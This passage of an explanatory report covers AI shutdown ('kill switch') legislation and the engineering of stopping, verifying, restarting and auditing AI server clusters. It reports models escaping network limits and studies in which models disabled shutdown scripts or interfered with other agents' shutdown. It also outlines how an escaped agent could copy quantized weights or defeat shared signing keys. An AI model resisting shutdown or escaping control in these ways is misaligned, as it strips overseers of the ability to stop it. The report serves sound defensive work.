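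The company would then have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to the company's servers.

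The draft gives companies 15 days to report an incident once they learn of it. A 10-minute approval period helps little if the only official who can order a shutdown learns of the incident two weeks later. The company could respond sooner on its own, but it doesn't need the Act to do so.

The Act might not have covered the July incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Act excludes incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured testing, and that the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. But the Act covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "technology" means an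 individual model, an unreleased one would not qualify.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul on 16 September blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

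The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, is about guidance rather than emergency orders. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to discover agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Frontier Act, which WLRN also describes, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

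California has paid more attention to whether a switch would work. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts to recommend changes to state law but, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes, did not require companies to install a switch. One proposal was a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying its effectiveness "on an ongoing basis", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

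Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

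Developers would also have to agree shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to take the AI off-switch from companies") reports that independent organisations would test the procedures periodically to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy its components to other servers. The value of those tests depends on the testers' independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel suggested the state consider assigning auditors itself.

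The recommendations are not binding, and California currently has no power to order such a shutdown. Legislators could start proposing bills when they returned on 7 December.

The draft AI Kill Switch Act does not require hardware attestation, and press accounts of the other bills and California's recommendations mention no such requirement. Technical standards could still include attestation. The Act would have Homeland Security publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and California's independent organisations would need some way to check a switch between visits.

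### Carrying out the order

The equipment has to authenticate every stop order, because anyone who can forge one can put a data centre out of action. The order should name the servers and the action, and carry a serial number so that nobody can reuse it. Authorised staff sign the order, and each approval-signing service checks the signatures independently. If the order comes from a government, the operator also needs a way to verify that the official is real, such as a signing key exchanged in advance.

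For the 40 servers, the shutdown could then go like this:

1. At 14:06, five minutes after the alarm, the operator issues the order, and the signing services stop renewing the servers' approvals.
2. Seconds later, the network switches block all the servers' traffic except messages to and from the verifier.
3. The operator revokes the agent's credentials, including those for outside services.
4. The control software sends an ordinary off command, which stops any server that still obeys it.
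5. On each remaining server, the watchdog timer resets the machine when its approval expires. The last approval runs out by 14:16, and enforcement takes another ten seconds.
6. Each server restarts into a small idle program that leaves the accelerators off, and sends the verifier fresh evidence.
7. Once the verifier has accepted the evidence, staff turn off the power.

The switches act before the off command so that an agent can't respond to the command by sending out one last password. They leave a path to the verifier because a fully disconnected server can't report that it has stopped. An intruder might also try to use this path, so the switches should limit how much data it carries, and the verifier must not forward anything to other machines.

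Cutting the power immediately would stop the servers sooner and would not depend on the start-up code. But a server without power can't sign evidence, so the operator would have to confirm the stop by other means. If the system is doing serious harm, cutting the power is worth the loss of signed evidence.

Both a reset and a power cut can destroy evidence, because a server's working memory may hold the agent's instructions, stolen passwords and programs that it never saved to disk. The operator could pause two of the 40 servers and copy their memory while resetting the other 38. Guillotine's "severed" level, which blocks every port but leaves the power on, would make this easier. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor has to pause the machine and copy its memory, so the result is unreliable if an intruder controls the hypervisor. If the model runs in a TEE, encryption may also prevent investigators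 from reading the copy.

The switch logs, the approval service's records and the last signed reports will survive a shutdown. Staff should collect these, then remove and copy the drives. A signed hash of each copy lets investigators detect later changes. The weights need more care because keeping them makes it possible to run the model again. The operator can encrypt them and divide control of the key among several people.

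### Confirming that it has stopped

Altered software can send a false confirmation, so the operator should rely on signed reports from the idle program. The verifier checks that the registers match that program and that the TPM's reset count has gone up. It also requests reports from all eight accelerators, in case one didn't reset with the rest of the server.

Suppose 37 of 40 servers pass attestation and three don't answer. Those three may have no power or no network connection, or they may be running normally while an intruder blocks their replies. Attestation can't distinguish these cases, so the operator needs physical evidence.

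| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Whether a server is using as much electricity as a busy one | A small program on the CPU, a slowed-down model, or a supply without a meter |
| Cooling | Whether a rack is still giving off heat | A single server among many, or a recent change, because equipment takes time to cool |
| Cameras | Whether someone has unplugged, moved or reconnected equipment | Any computation, and anything outside the picture |
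| Inspection | Whether the power and network cables are disconnected, and whether extra machines are present | Equipment in another building, or changes after the inspector leaves |

Power meters are useful for confirming a shutdown if each one measures a small enough group of machines. Suppose a busy server draws 10 kilowatts and an idle one draws 2. The whole cluster would draw 12.5 megawatts at full load, so a meter with an error of 1 per cent of that load could be wrong by 125 kilowatts, enough to hide 15 busy servers that should be idle. A separate meter on each server would reveal even one, but the readings must travel over a network that the AI system can't alter.

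If three servers haven't responded, the quickest check is to send someone to unplug them. At two minutes per server, one person could inspect all 40 in 80 minutes, but would need almost 42 hours to inspect all 1,250. Inspectors could start with the servers that haven't responded and then check a random sample of the rest.

To confirm a shutdown by an unwilling operator, an outside authority should begin with physical evidence, since the operator may have extracted the keys that sign the attestation reports. The draft legislation from the U.S. House of Representatives would require Homeland Security to verify a shutdown "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". That wording would let the department rely on telemetry alone, even though the company under suspicion might have produced it.

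A complete set of signed reports, meter readings and inspections would still only cover the machines that the operator knew to check.

### Restarting safely

The idle program may be trustworthy, but the drives still hold whatever the agent left on them. The agent could have hidden a script that runs at the next start, changed the containment policy or saved instructions for a later copy of itself. Staff should treat all the storage as suspect and reinstall everything on blank drives, using copies that the affected servers could never write to. Keeping the old drives as evidence also removes the temptation to clean and reuse them.

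The operator should replace every credential that the 40 servers could read, and any that those credentials could have unlocked, not just the passwords the agent is known to have used. An agent that obtained an administrator's password could have used it to create its own accounts, so staff should also compare the current accounts with an earlier list.

The verifier then releases the key to the weights only to servers that have started in an approved state. If a flaw in the approved software let the agent out, the operator has to fix the flaw and update the reference values first, because reinstalling the same version would pass the check but leave the flaw in place. If the model itself initiated the attack, corrected software may not be enough, and the operator may need to retrain the model, restrict it further or leave it off.

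Restarting should require approval from more people than stopping, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. At least one approver should not be responsible for meeting the operator's deadlines, and the approvers should not rely on the AI system's account of what went wrong. They could first restart five servers with no outside connections, watch them for a day, and then reconnect the rest in groups.

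A government order also needs a way to end. Under California's proposal, officials would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. The AI Kill Switch Act draft allows companies to appeal but has no separate procedure for lifting an order. A company that fixed the problem in a week would have missed the 48-hour deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider. It could go to court within 60 days or hope the Secretary withdrew the order.

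### Copies on other machines

Attestation can show that 40 enrolled servers have stopped, but it can't show that nobody is running a copy of the model somewhere else.

The switch logs provide a first clue to whether someone has copied the model out of the cluster. If the model occupies one terabyte and the logs show that only 20 gigabytes left, nobody sent out a full copy by that route. But storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the model to 250 gigabytes, small enough to fit in the combined memory of eight consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Such a copy might run slowly and make more mistakes, but the cards would have no watchdog or licence check to stop it. The logs also have to cover the whole period since the operator last had good reason to think the weights were secure, and they don't record copies carried out on a drive.

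An escaped agent may not need the weights, because its program and notes could fit in a small file and it could call another company's model through a stolen account. That company would then be the intervention owner and could close the account if the operator told it what to look for.

Several proposals could help trace copies. The guidelines in the Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations find the agents on their networks. California's plan to involve cloud providers in shutdown procedures could make it quicker to ask them about suspicious accounts or large uploads. Giving agents identities would let networks turn away any agent without one, although an escaped agent could steal an identity or pretend to be a person. The location checks discussed earlier could help find a stolen accelerator if it is online, but they don't show which model it is running.

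None of these would reliably find every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, called a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

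According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers, and treats a full shutdown as a last resort. Even the broadest measures would miss some copies. Disconnecting a region from the internet would leave a copy running on a machine inside it, and cutting power to data centres would not stop one running on eight graphics cards in somebody's house. Both measures would interrupt hospitals, businesses and the communications people need to coordinate a response.

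If the switch logs show that 600 gigabytes left the cluster and nobody can explain why, the operator should assume that a copy exists. The operator should warn cloud providers and other likely targets even if all 40 servers have confirmed that they stopped.

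## Setting and testing reliability requirements

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

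OpenAI's detection worked that day, but its stop mechanism did not. Calling a shutdown "reliable" does not distinguish between the two, so a designer needs separate requirements, each with a test that the system could fail.

### Seven requirements

The table gives a test for each requirement. The targets are illustrative and apply to the example cluster of 1,250 servers.

| Requirement | Test | Illustrative target |
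|---|---|---|
| Stops when ordered | Send genuine stop orders to randomly chosen busy servers and count how many keep running | At most a 1 per cent chance that any server in the cluster keeps running |
| Stops within a stated time | Stage a harmless imitation of an attack and time each step until the accelerators are idle | 16 minutes and 10 seconds for the slowest server |
| Stops on every machine | Order a full stop, then compare each server's power reading with an inventory stored outside the cluster | All 1,250 servers, with no scripts or queued work still active |
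| Stops despite lost network or power | Unplug servers from the network, disconnect the verifiers, and cut and restore a rack's power | Every affected server stops by the time its approval expires, and stays stopped |
| Rarely stops by mistake | Count false stops over months that include updates, repairs and verifier failures | One per server every ten years, and none across the whole cluster |
| Resists misuse | Give testers one key holder's credentials and control of a server, and ask them to force a stop or prevent one | They can do neither |
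| Restarts only into an approved state | Try to restart servers with old firmware, a looser containment policy or the wrong model | The verifier refuses every attempt |

The timing test should start when the imitation attack starts, not when somebody issues the stop order. In the September incident, up to 168 minutes passed between the model's first contact with the chatbot and the end of the run. The result should be the slowest server's time, because an average could hide a server that took an hour.

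Checking every machine includes checking work that an agent has already handed to another system. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction just before it stops. The payment may still go through, so testers should look for pending instructions in the services the agent could reach.

The restart test should leave the operator's automatic deployment tools switched on. In one outage, OpenAI restored service by removing a faulty configuration, but a bug in its deployment system let an automated process reinstall it, causing a second disruption. After a shutdown, a similar bug could let deployment tools reinstall the software that allowed an agent to escape.

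Making a stop easier to trigger reduces the risk that it comes too late but increases the risk of a false stop, so the operator needs a target for each. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates this conflict with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Massachusetts and his shirt tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure riders.

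### Failure on demand

Refineries and chemical plants have long had to set reliability targets for their automatic shutdown systems. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and the field it covers is called functional safety. Its main measure for a system that rarely has to act is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not work when it is needed.

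The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected. For example, the contacts might weld together in a relay that should cut a server's power. The server runs normally, and nobody notices the fault until the relay has to open. To find such faults, engineers run proof tests, in which they operate the safety system and check that it worked.

If dangerous undetected faults occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that one is present t hours after a successful test is about λt. This rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, where T is the time between tests. The average is therefore:

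probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

For example, let λ be 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one fault in 114 years of operation. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the average probability is 0.0044. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.00037 because a fault goes unnoticed for less time.

A second, redundant channel also helps. A server might have both a watchdog timer and a power controller, either of which is enough to stop it. If their faults were completely independent, the chance that both had failed would be tiny. In practice, some faults affect both, such as a flood, a wiring mistake or a bad batch of relays. Engineers write β for the share of faults that have a common cause, and approximate the result as:

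probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term covers independent faults in both channels, and the second covers shared causes. With β at 5 per cent and yearly tests, independent faults contribute 0.000023 and shared causes contribute 0.00022. Shared causes account for about 90 per cent of the total, even though they produce only one fault in twenty.

| Design | Proof tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
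|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Yearly | 0.0044 | 230 stop orders |
| One channel | Monthly | 0.00037 | 2,700 stop orders |
| Two channels, 5 per cent shared causes | Yearly | 0.00024 | 4,100 stop orders |
| Two channels, 5 per cent shared causes | Monthly | 0.000018 | 54,000 stop orders |

IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers probabilities between 0.1 and 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers those between 0.0001 and 0.00001. On probability alone, the single channel would reach SIL 2 with yearly tests and SIL 3 with monthly tests. The standard also sets requirements for the architecture and for how engineers specify, design and check a system, so a calculated probability in the right range isn't enough to claim a level.

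All of these figures assume that a proof test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test confirms that the watchdog timer sends its reset signal, but not that the accelerators reset. If the test misses 10 per cent of dangerous faults, those faults can remain for the server's whole life. Over five years, the average probability would be about 0.0025, nearly seven times the figure for a perfect monthly test.

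Attestation can reduce λ by revealing some faults between proof tests. If every approval renewal includes a measurement of the watchdog's settings, the verifier will soon detect a timer that somebody has turned off. It can't detect welded relay contacts, because they don't change any measurement. To find those, the operator still has to cut the power and see whether the server stops.

### From one server to 1,250

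A probability that sounds low for one server can be too high for a cluster. If each server independently has a 0.001 chance of ignoring a stop order, the chance that at least one of the 1,250 keeps running is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 71 per cent

To bring this down to 1 per cent, each server's probability of failure would have to be about 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is stricter than the SIL 4 range. With the illustrative fault rate, the operator would have to test a single-channel design every 16 hours. A two-channel design in which 5 per cent of faults have shared causes would need a test about every 13 days, which would still interrupt a busy cluster often.

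A separate way to stop the whole building, such as cutting its power, would be more practical. If this fallback fails once in 100 attempts, and its failures are independent of the servers' failures, the chance that anything keeps running falls from 71 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. The fallback doesn't need to be very reliable because a server keeps running only if both methods fail. But the operator has to notice that a server is still running and be willing to stop everything else in the building.

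The 71 per cent figure also assumes that the servers fail independently. If one bug affected all 1,250 servers and had a 0.001 chance of appearing during a stop, the chance that any server would keep running would be only 0.1 per cent, but if the bug appeared, the entire cluster would keep running. The average number of servers still running after a stop is 1.25 in both cases, so an operator who reported only the average would hide a large difference in risk.

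Failures can also be concentrated in a few machines. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which describes a simulator for planning large AI clusters, distinguishes random failures, such as a memory error caused by a cosmic ray, from systematic ones caused by things like manufacturing defects or configuration errors. The paper cites earlier work in which a small share of servers accounted for most systematic failures. Shutdown failures could be concentrated in the same way. A server whose reset wire was never connected will fail every time, whatever the cluster's average failure rate, and testing a sample of other servers won't reveal it.

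### Counting false stops

One false stop per server every ten years amounts to 125 a year across the cluster, or about one every three days. The harm depends on how the cluster is used. If each server runs its own copy of a model, customers may hardly notice a stop. If a training job runs on many servers at once, one false stop normally forces the whole job to restart from its last saved state.

For comparison, Pattabiraman and colleagues cite Meta's report of 466 failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models, or almost nine a day. The clusters are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that operators of large training jobs already handle failures far more often than once every three days. They keep spare servers ready to take over, and these spares would also cover isolated false stops if the verifier had already approved the servers.

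A false stop of the whole cluster is much more serious, because it would stop as many servers as ten years of isolated false stops at the illustrative rate and leave no spares in the cluster to take over. An outage at OpenAI shows how this might start. A scheduled operating-system update restarted the network service on some of its servers. The restart conflicted with other software and removed all of those servers' network routes, and the availability of OpenAI's programming interface fell to 75 per cent. If the affected servers had needed a new approval every ten minutes, all of them would have stopped.

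Redundancy can make false stops more common. If either of two channels can stop a server, their false stops add up, so the example rate could double to 250 a year. Industrial plants often install three channels and shut down only if at least two signal a stop. One faulty channel then can't cause a false stop or prevent a real one. For AI servers, this would mean paying for and maintaining a third channel on every machine.

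### When somebody causes the failures

The calculations so far treat faults as accidents. Engineers can estimate λ from the history of similar relays because accidental failures are not deliberately timed. An intruder or a capable AI system might choose when to attack, disable both channels together and leave no sign during a proof test. Neither λ nor a 5 per cent figure for β measures the likelihood of such an attack.

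Accidental faults cause the two-channel design with yearly tests to fail about once in 4,100 stop orders. But if the watchdog and the power controller both accept commands signed with the same key, an intruder with that key can keep the watchdog running and tell the power controller to leave the power on, so the stop fails every time. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that an intruder has the key when the order comes, the overall probability of failure is about 0.01, roughly 40 times the figure for accidental faults alone. Accidental faults then have little effect on the total, even if their probability was calculated correctly.

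If both channels share a firmware image or supplier, they can fail in the same way, much as one design flaw could defeat thousands of identical security blocks on a chip.

To look for these weak points, a designer can list everything each channel depends on, then assume that an attacker controls one item at a time:

| What the attacker controls | What could fail together | What should still stop the servers |
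|---|---|---|
| The approval-signing key | Every watchdog timer that accepts it | A power controller that uses a different key |
| The firmware supplier's signing key | Every device that installs the supplier's updates | A switch or relay from another manufacturer |
| An administrator's account | The control software and any power controller the account can reach | A timer that doesn't accept commands from that account |
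| The data centre's network | Off commands and remote power controls | Expiry of the current approvals |

If nothing belongs in the last column, the design has a single point of failure. The exercise doesn't produce a probability, but it can be more useful than improving λ, because an attacker needs only one such weakness. It should also include people, since one engineer who can update both channels is a shared cause even if the channels use different hardware.

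There is some evidence that AI systems would interfere with a stop. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites tests by Palisade Research in which leading reasoning models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 study by Amelie Knecht and colleagues that tested whether 17 models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. The models interfered in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents and 8.4 per cent of control runs. Both studies took place in controlled environments, so the percentages do not estimate what would happen in a data centre, but they are a good reason not to treat the system's behaviour as random.

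### Proofs and separate designs

Formal verification, the method behind NVIDIA's policy prover, can show that a design always follows a stated rule. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs. A proof could show that a timer always sends a reset signal when an approval expires, but not that the signal reaches the accelerators or that ten minutes is a sensible time limit.

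Dobrin and Chmiel's *Unfireable Safety Kernel* describes a recent example, a separate program that has to approve an agent's actions before they take effect. An agent can't start without the kernel, and if the kernel is unreachable or gives an unreadable answer, the action doesn't happen. The developers used one program to prove this fail-closed rule for a simplified model of the kernel and another to check the code that makes the real decisions. These results are a vendor's claims, because Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which developed the kernel.

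The kernel's developers assume that the host machine and the systems holding the operator's keys are trustworthy. An operator who misused the key could authorise harmful actions, and a planned safeguard requiring approval from several people does not exist yet. An attacker could also overload the kernel, but because it fails closed, this would cause a false stop rather than let the agent act freely.

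When they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, the new version gave identical output in 1,000 test cases, but a daily comparison with the live system found nine differences that their checks before release had missed. A shutdown operator should likewise keep testing the installed system after the proof is complete.

Building safeguards to different designs reduces the number of single mistakes or stolen keys that could defeat them all. The power controller might come from a different manufacturer than the watchdog, with its own software, key and staff. A review can establish that the two share no known dependency, but it can't rule out an unknown one, such as a chip that both manufacturers buy from the same factory. Separate teams can also make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification. For example, if it omits the management controller's network port,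 both teams may leave the port open.

### Adversarial tests and live drills

In an adversarial test, people or AI systems try to defeat the shutdown. If they succeed, the operator has found a weakness, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. Dobrin and Chmiel connected their kernel to an AI system that could modify itself and built an opponent that tried to make the system escape. The opponent attempted 1,000 modifications, and the kernel rejected all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts. It also rejected 300 further modifications after the operator used the kill switch.

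Even if those 704 attempts had been a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But attackers don't make attempts at random, and once they find a method that works, they can use it every time. The kernel's developers also built the opponent, so it may have missed the same weaknesses they did. Outside testers with time, source code and a reward for success would provide better evidence.

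Testers should let agents work together during shutdown tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and have no access to its systems. It says organisations must run the drill on agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what a group can do. In the July incident, around 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages although they were supposed to work separately.

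A live drill tests what a proof leaves out, including the wiring, the staff and whether anyone can find the phone number of the person authorized to act. It should run on the real equipment with a normal workload, because staff who always move the work elsewhere first learn only that they can stop an idle server.

The example operator could order a real stop on 25 randomly chosen servers every week, without repeats, and cover the cluster in 50 weeks. This would find the server with the unconnected reset wire. Staff could combine many of the tests with repairs and updates that already require a restart. Some drills should be unannounced, so that the results include the time it takes to wake someone at night. The operator could also disconnect one verifier or make one key holder unavailable, to test whether the others can still carry out a stop.

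Drills provide only weak evidence that failure is very unlikely. After a year of 1,250 server stops without a failure, each server's chance of failing to stop could still be as high as 0.24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attempt to stop the whole cluster would have a 95 per cent chance of leaving at least one server running. To show by drills alone that the chance of leaving any server running is below 1 per cent, the operator would need about 300 full-cluster stops without a single failure. No operator is likely to do that, so a strict target has to rest partly on component tests, analysis of shared causes of failure and an independent fallback.

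A drill result may also no longer hold after a firmware update or a change of model. In addition, an AI system that recognises a drill might behave better than it would in a real emergency. The drill should therefore include servers that a tester fully controls and tries to keep running, so that the result depends less on whether the AI system cooperates.

### Requirements for people and organisations

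The calculations and drills assume that somebody will order the stop in time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how that assumption could fail. They used public documents to model a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent, then analyzed it with three methods that safety engineers developed for complex systems. They rejected methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failure of individual parts, because a company can lose control of its AI even when every part works as designed.

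One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), identifies unsafe control actions. For the coding agent, one such action is a kill command that arrives after the agent has done harm. This could happen because the decision procedure is slow or an alert waits in a queue. A test of the watchdog timer would find neither problem, so the operator needs to time the whole response, as in the second requirement in the table.

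Another method is to examine who is responsible for each decision. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents described the power to pause or restrict an AI system without saying who held it. The documents named someone who could expand the system's deployment, but no one who could reduce it. A company may have assigned the job internally, but outsiders can't confirm it. A good requirement would name both the person who can order a stop and that person's deputy, and a drill could check that the deputy can order one alone.

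The third method looks at how ordinary work can gradually weaken safeguards. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change may be sensible, but they all weaken the safeguards, so ordinary work is a shared cause of failure that the wiring diagram doesn't show. Operators may also cut back monitoring after a quiet year to save money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it monitors.

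A new model can suddenly cause the same problem, because the company may have tuned its monitors to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues would require the company to detect when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards, and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For shutdown, this means repeating the adversarial tests before a new model gets access to the cluster, even if the timers and switches haven't changed.

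These requirements complement those from functional safety. IEC 61508 provides numbers for relays and timers, while the systems methods identify missing authority, slow decisions and gradual neglect. Carlucci and colleagues don't estimate how likely these problems are, because the necessary data isn't public. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and describe the results as candidates for a company to check rather than a complete list. The method for gradual decline assumes everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an AI system that deliberately works around the controls.

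### What AI developers have published

OpenAI has published a figure for one of the seven requirements. On 9 November 2026, it introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. When somebody stops a job, Control Room refuses its later requests. The delay comes from storing recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, so a stored permission works much like a very short-lived approval. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

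The service doesn't rely on the research job's own code to carry out the stop, which should prevent at least some failures like the one in September. If Control Room had worked as described and received a stop order as soon as the reviewer acknowledged the alert, the model would have been unable to produce output after about 18 minutes and 35 seconds. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for judging an alert, the total would have been about 46 minutes. The published limit covers only the last and shortest part of the response.

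Control Room also fails closed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI has introduced Control Room, a system that stops an AI model in 35 seconds") reports that an outage already blocks all requests in frontier-model research, and that OpenAI planned to extend this to other research within days. The company also continually checks for models running outside the system, which addresses the requirement to stop every machine. However, Raj notes that the service doesn't cover the models OpenAI runs for customers, which have their own means of shutdown.

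CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a research process may keep running after Control Room cuts off its model. A test should therefore check for activity in the process as well as output from the model. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not released independent test results or said how many jobs it has stopped or how many false alerts led to a stop. The accounts of Control Room do not mention hardware attestation. Without it, an intruder who could alter the software running the model might be able to skip the check.

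No AI developer appears to have published the results of a live shutdown drill, or a target for the probability that a shutdown fails. OpenAI holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss possible scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who decides, but they don't test whether a server turns off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways to shut their systems down. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that he left the technical requirements, and how to verify them, to the wider policy debate.

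Laws rarely require more. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. A regulator could add a maximum stopping time and a schedule of drills to such a rule without prescribing a particular chip or timer.

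Operators may object that detailed results would help attackers, and an exact list of untested servers or temporary security exceptions could. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. The public could then see the slowest stop time and the numbers of failed drills and false stops each year, while the auditor checked which servers had failed and whether anyone had repaired them.
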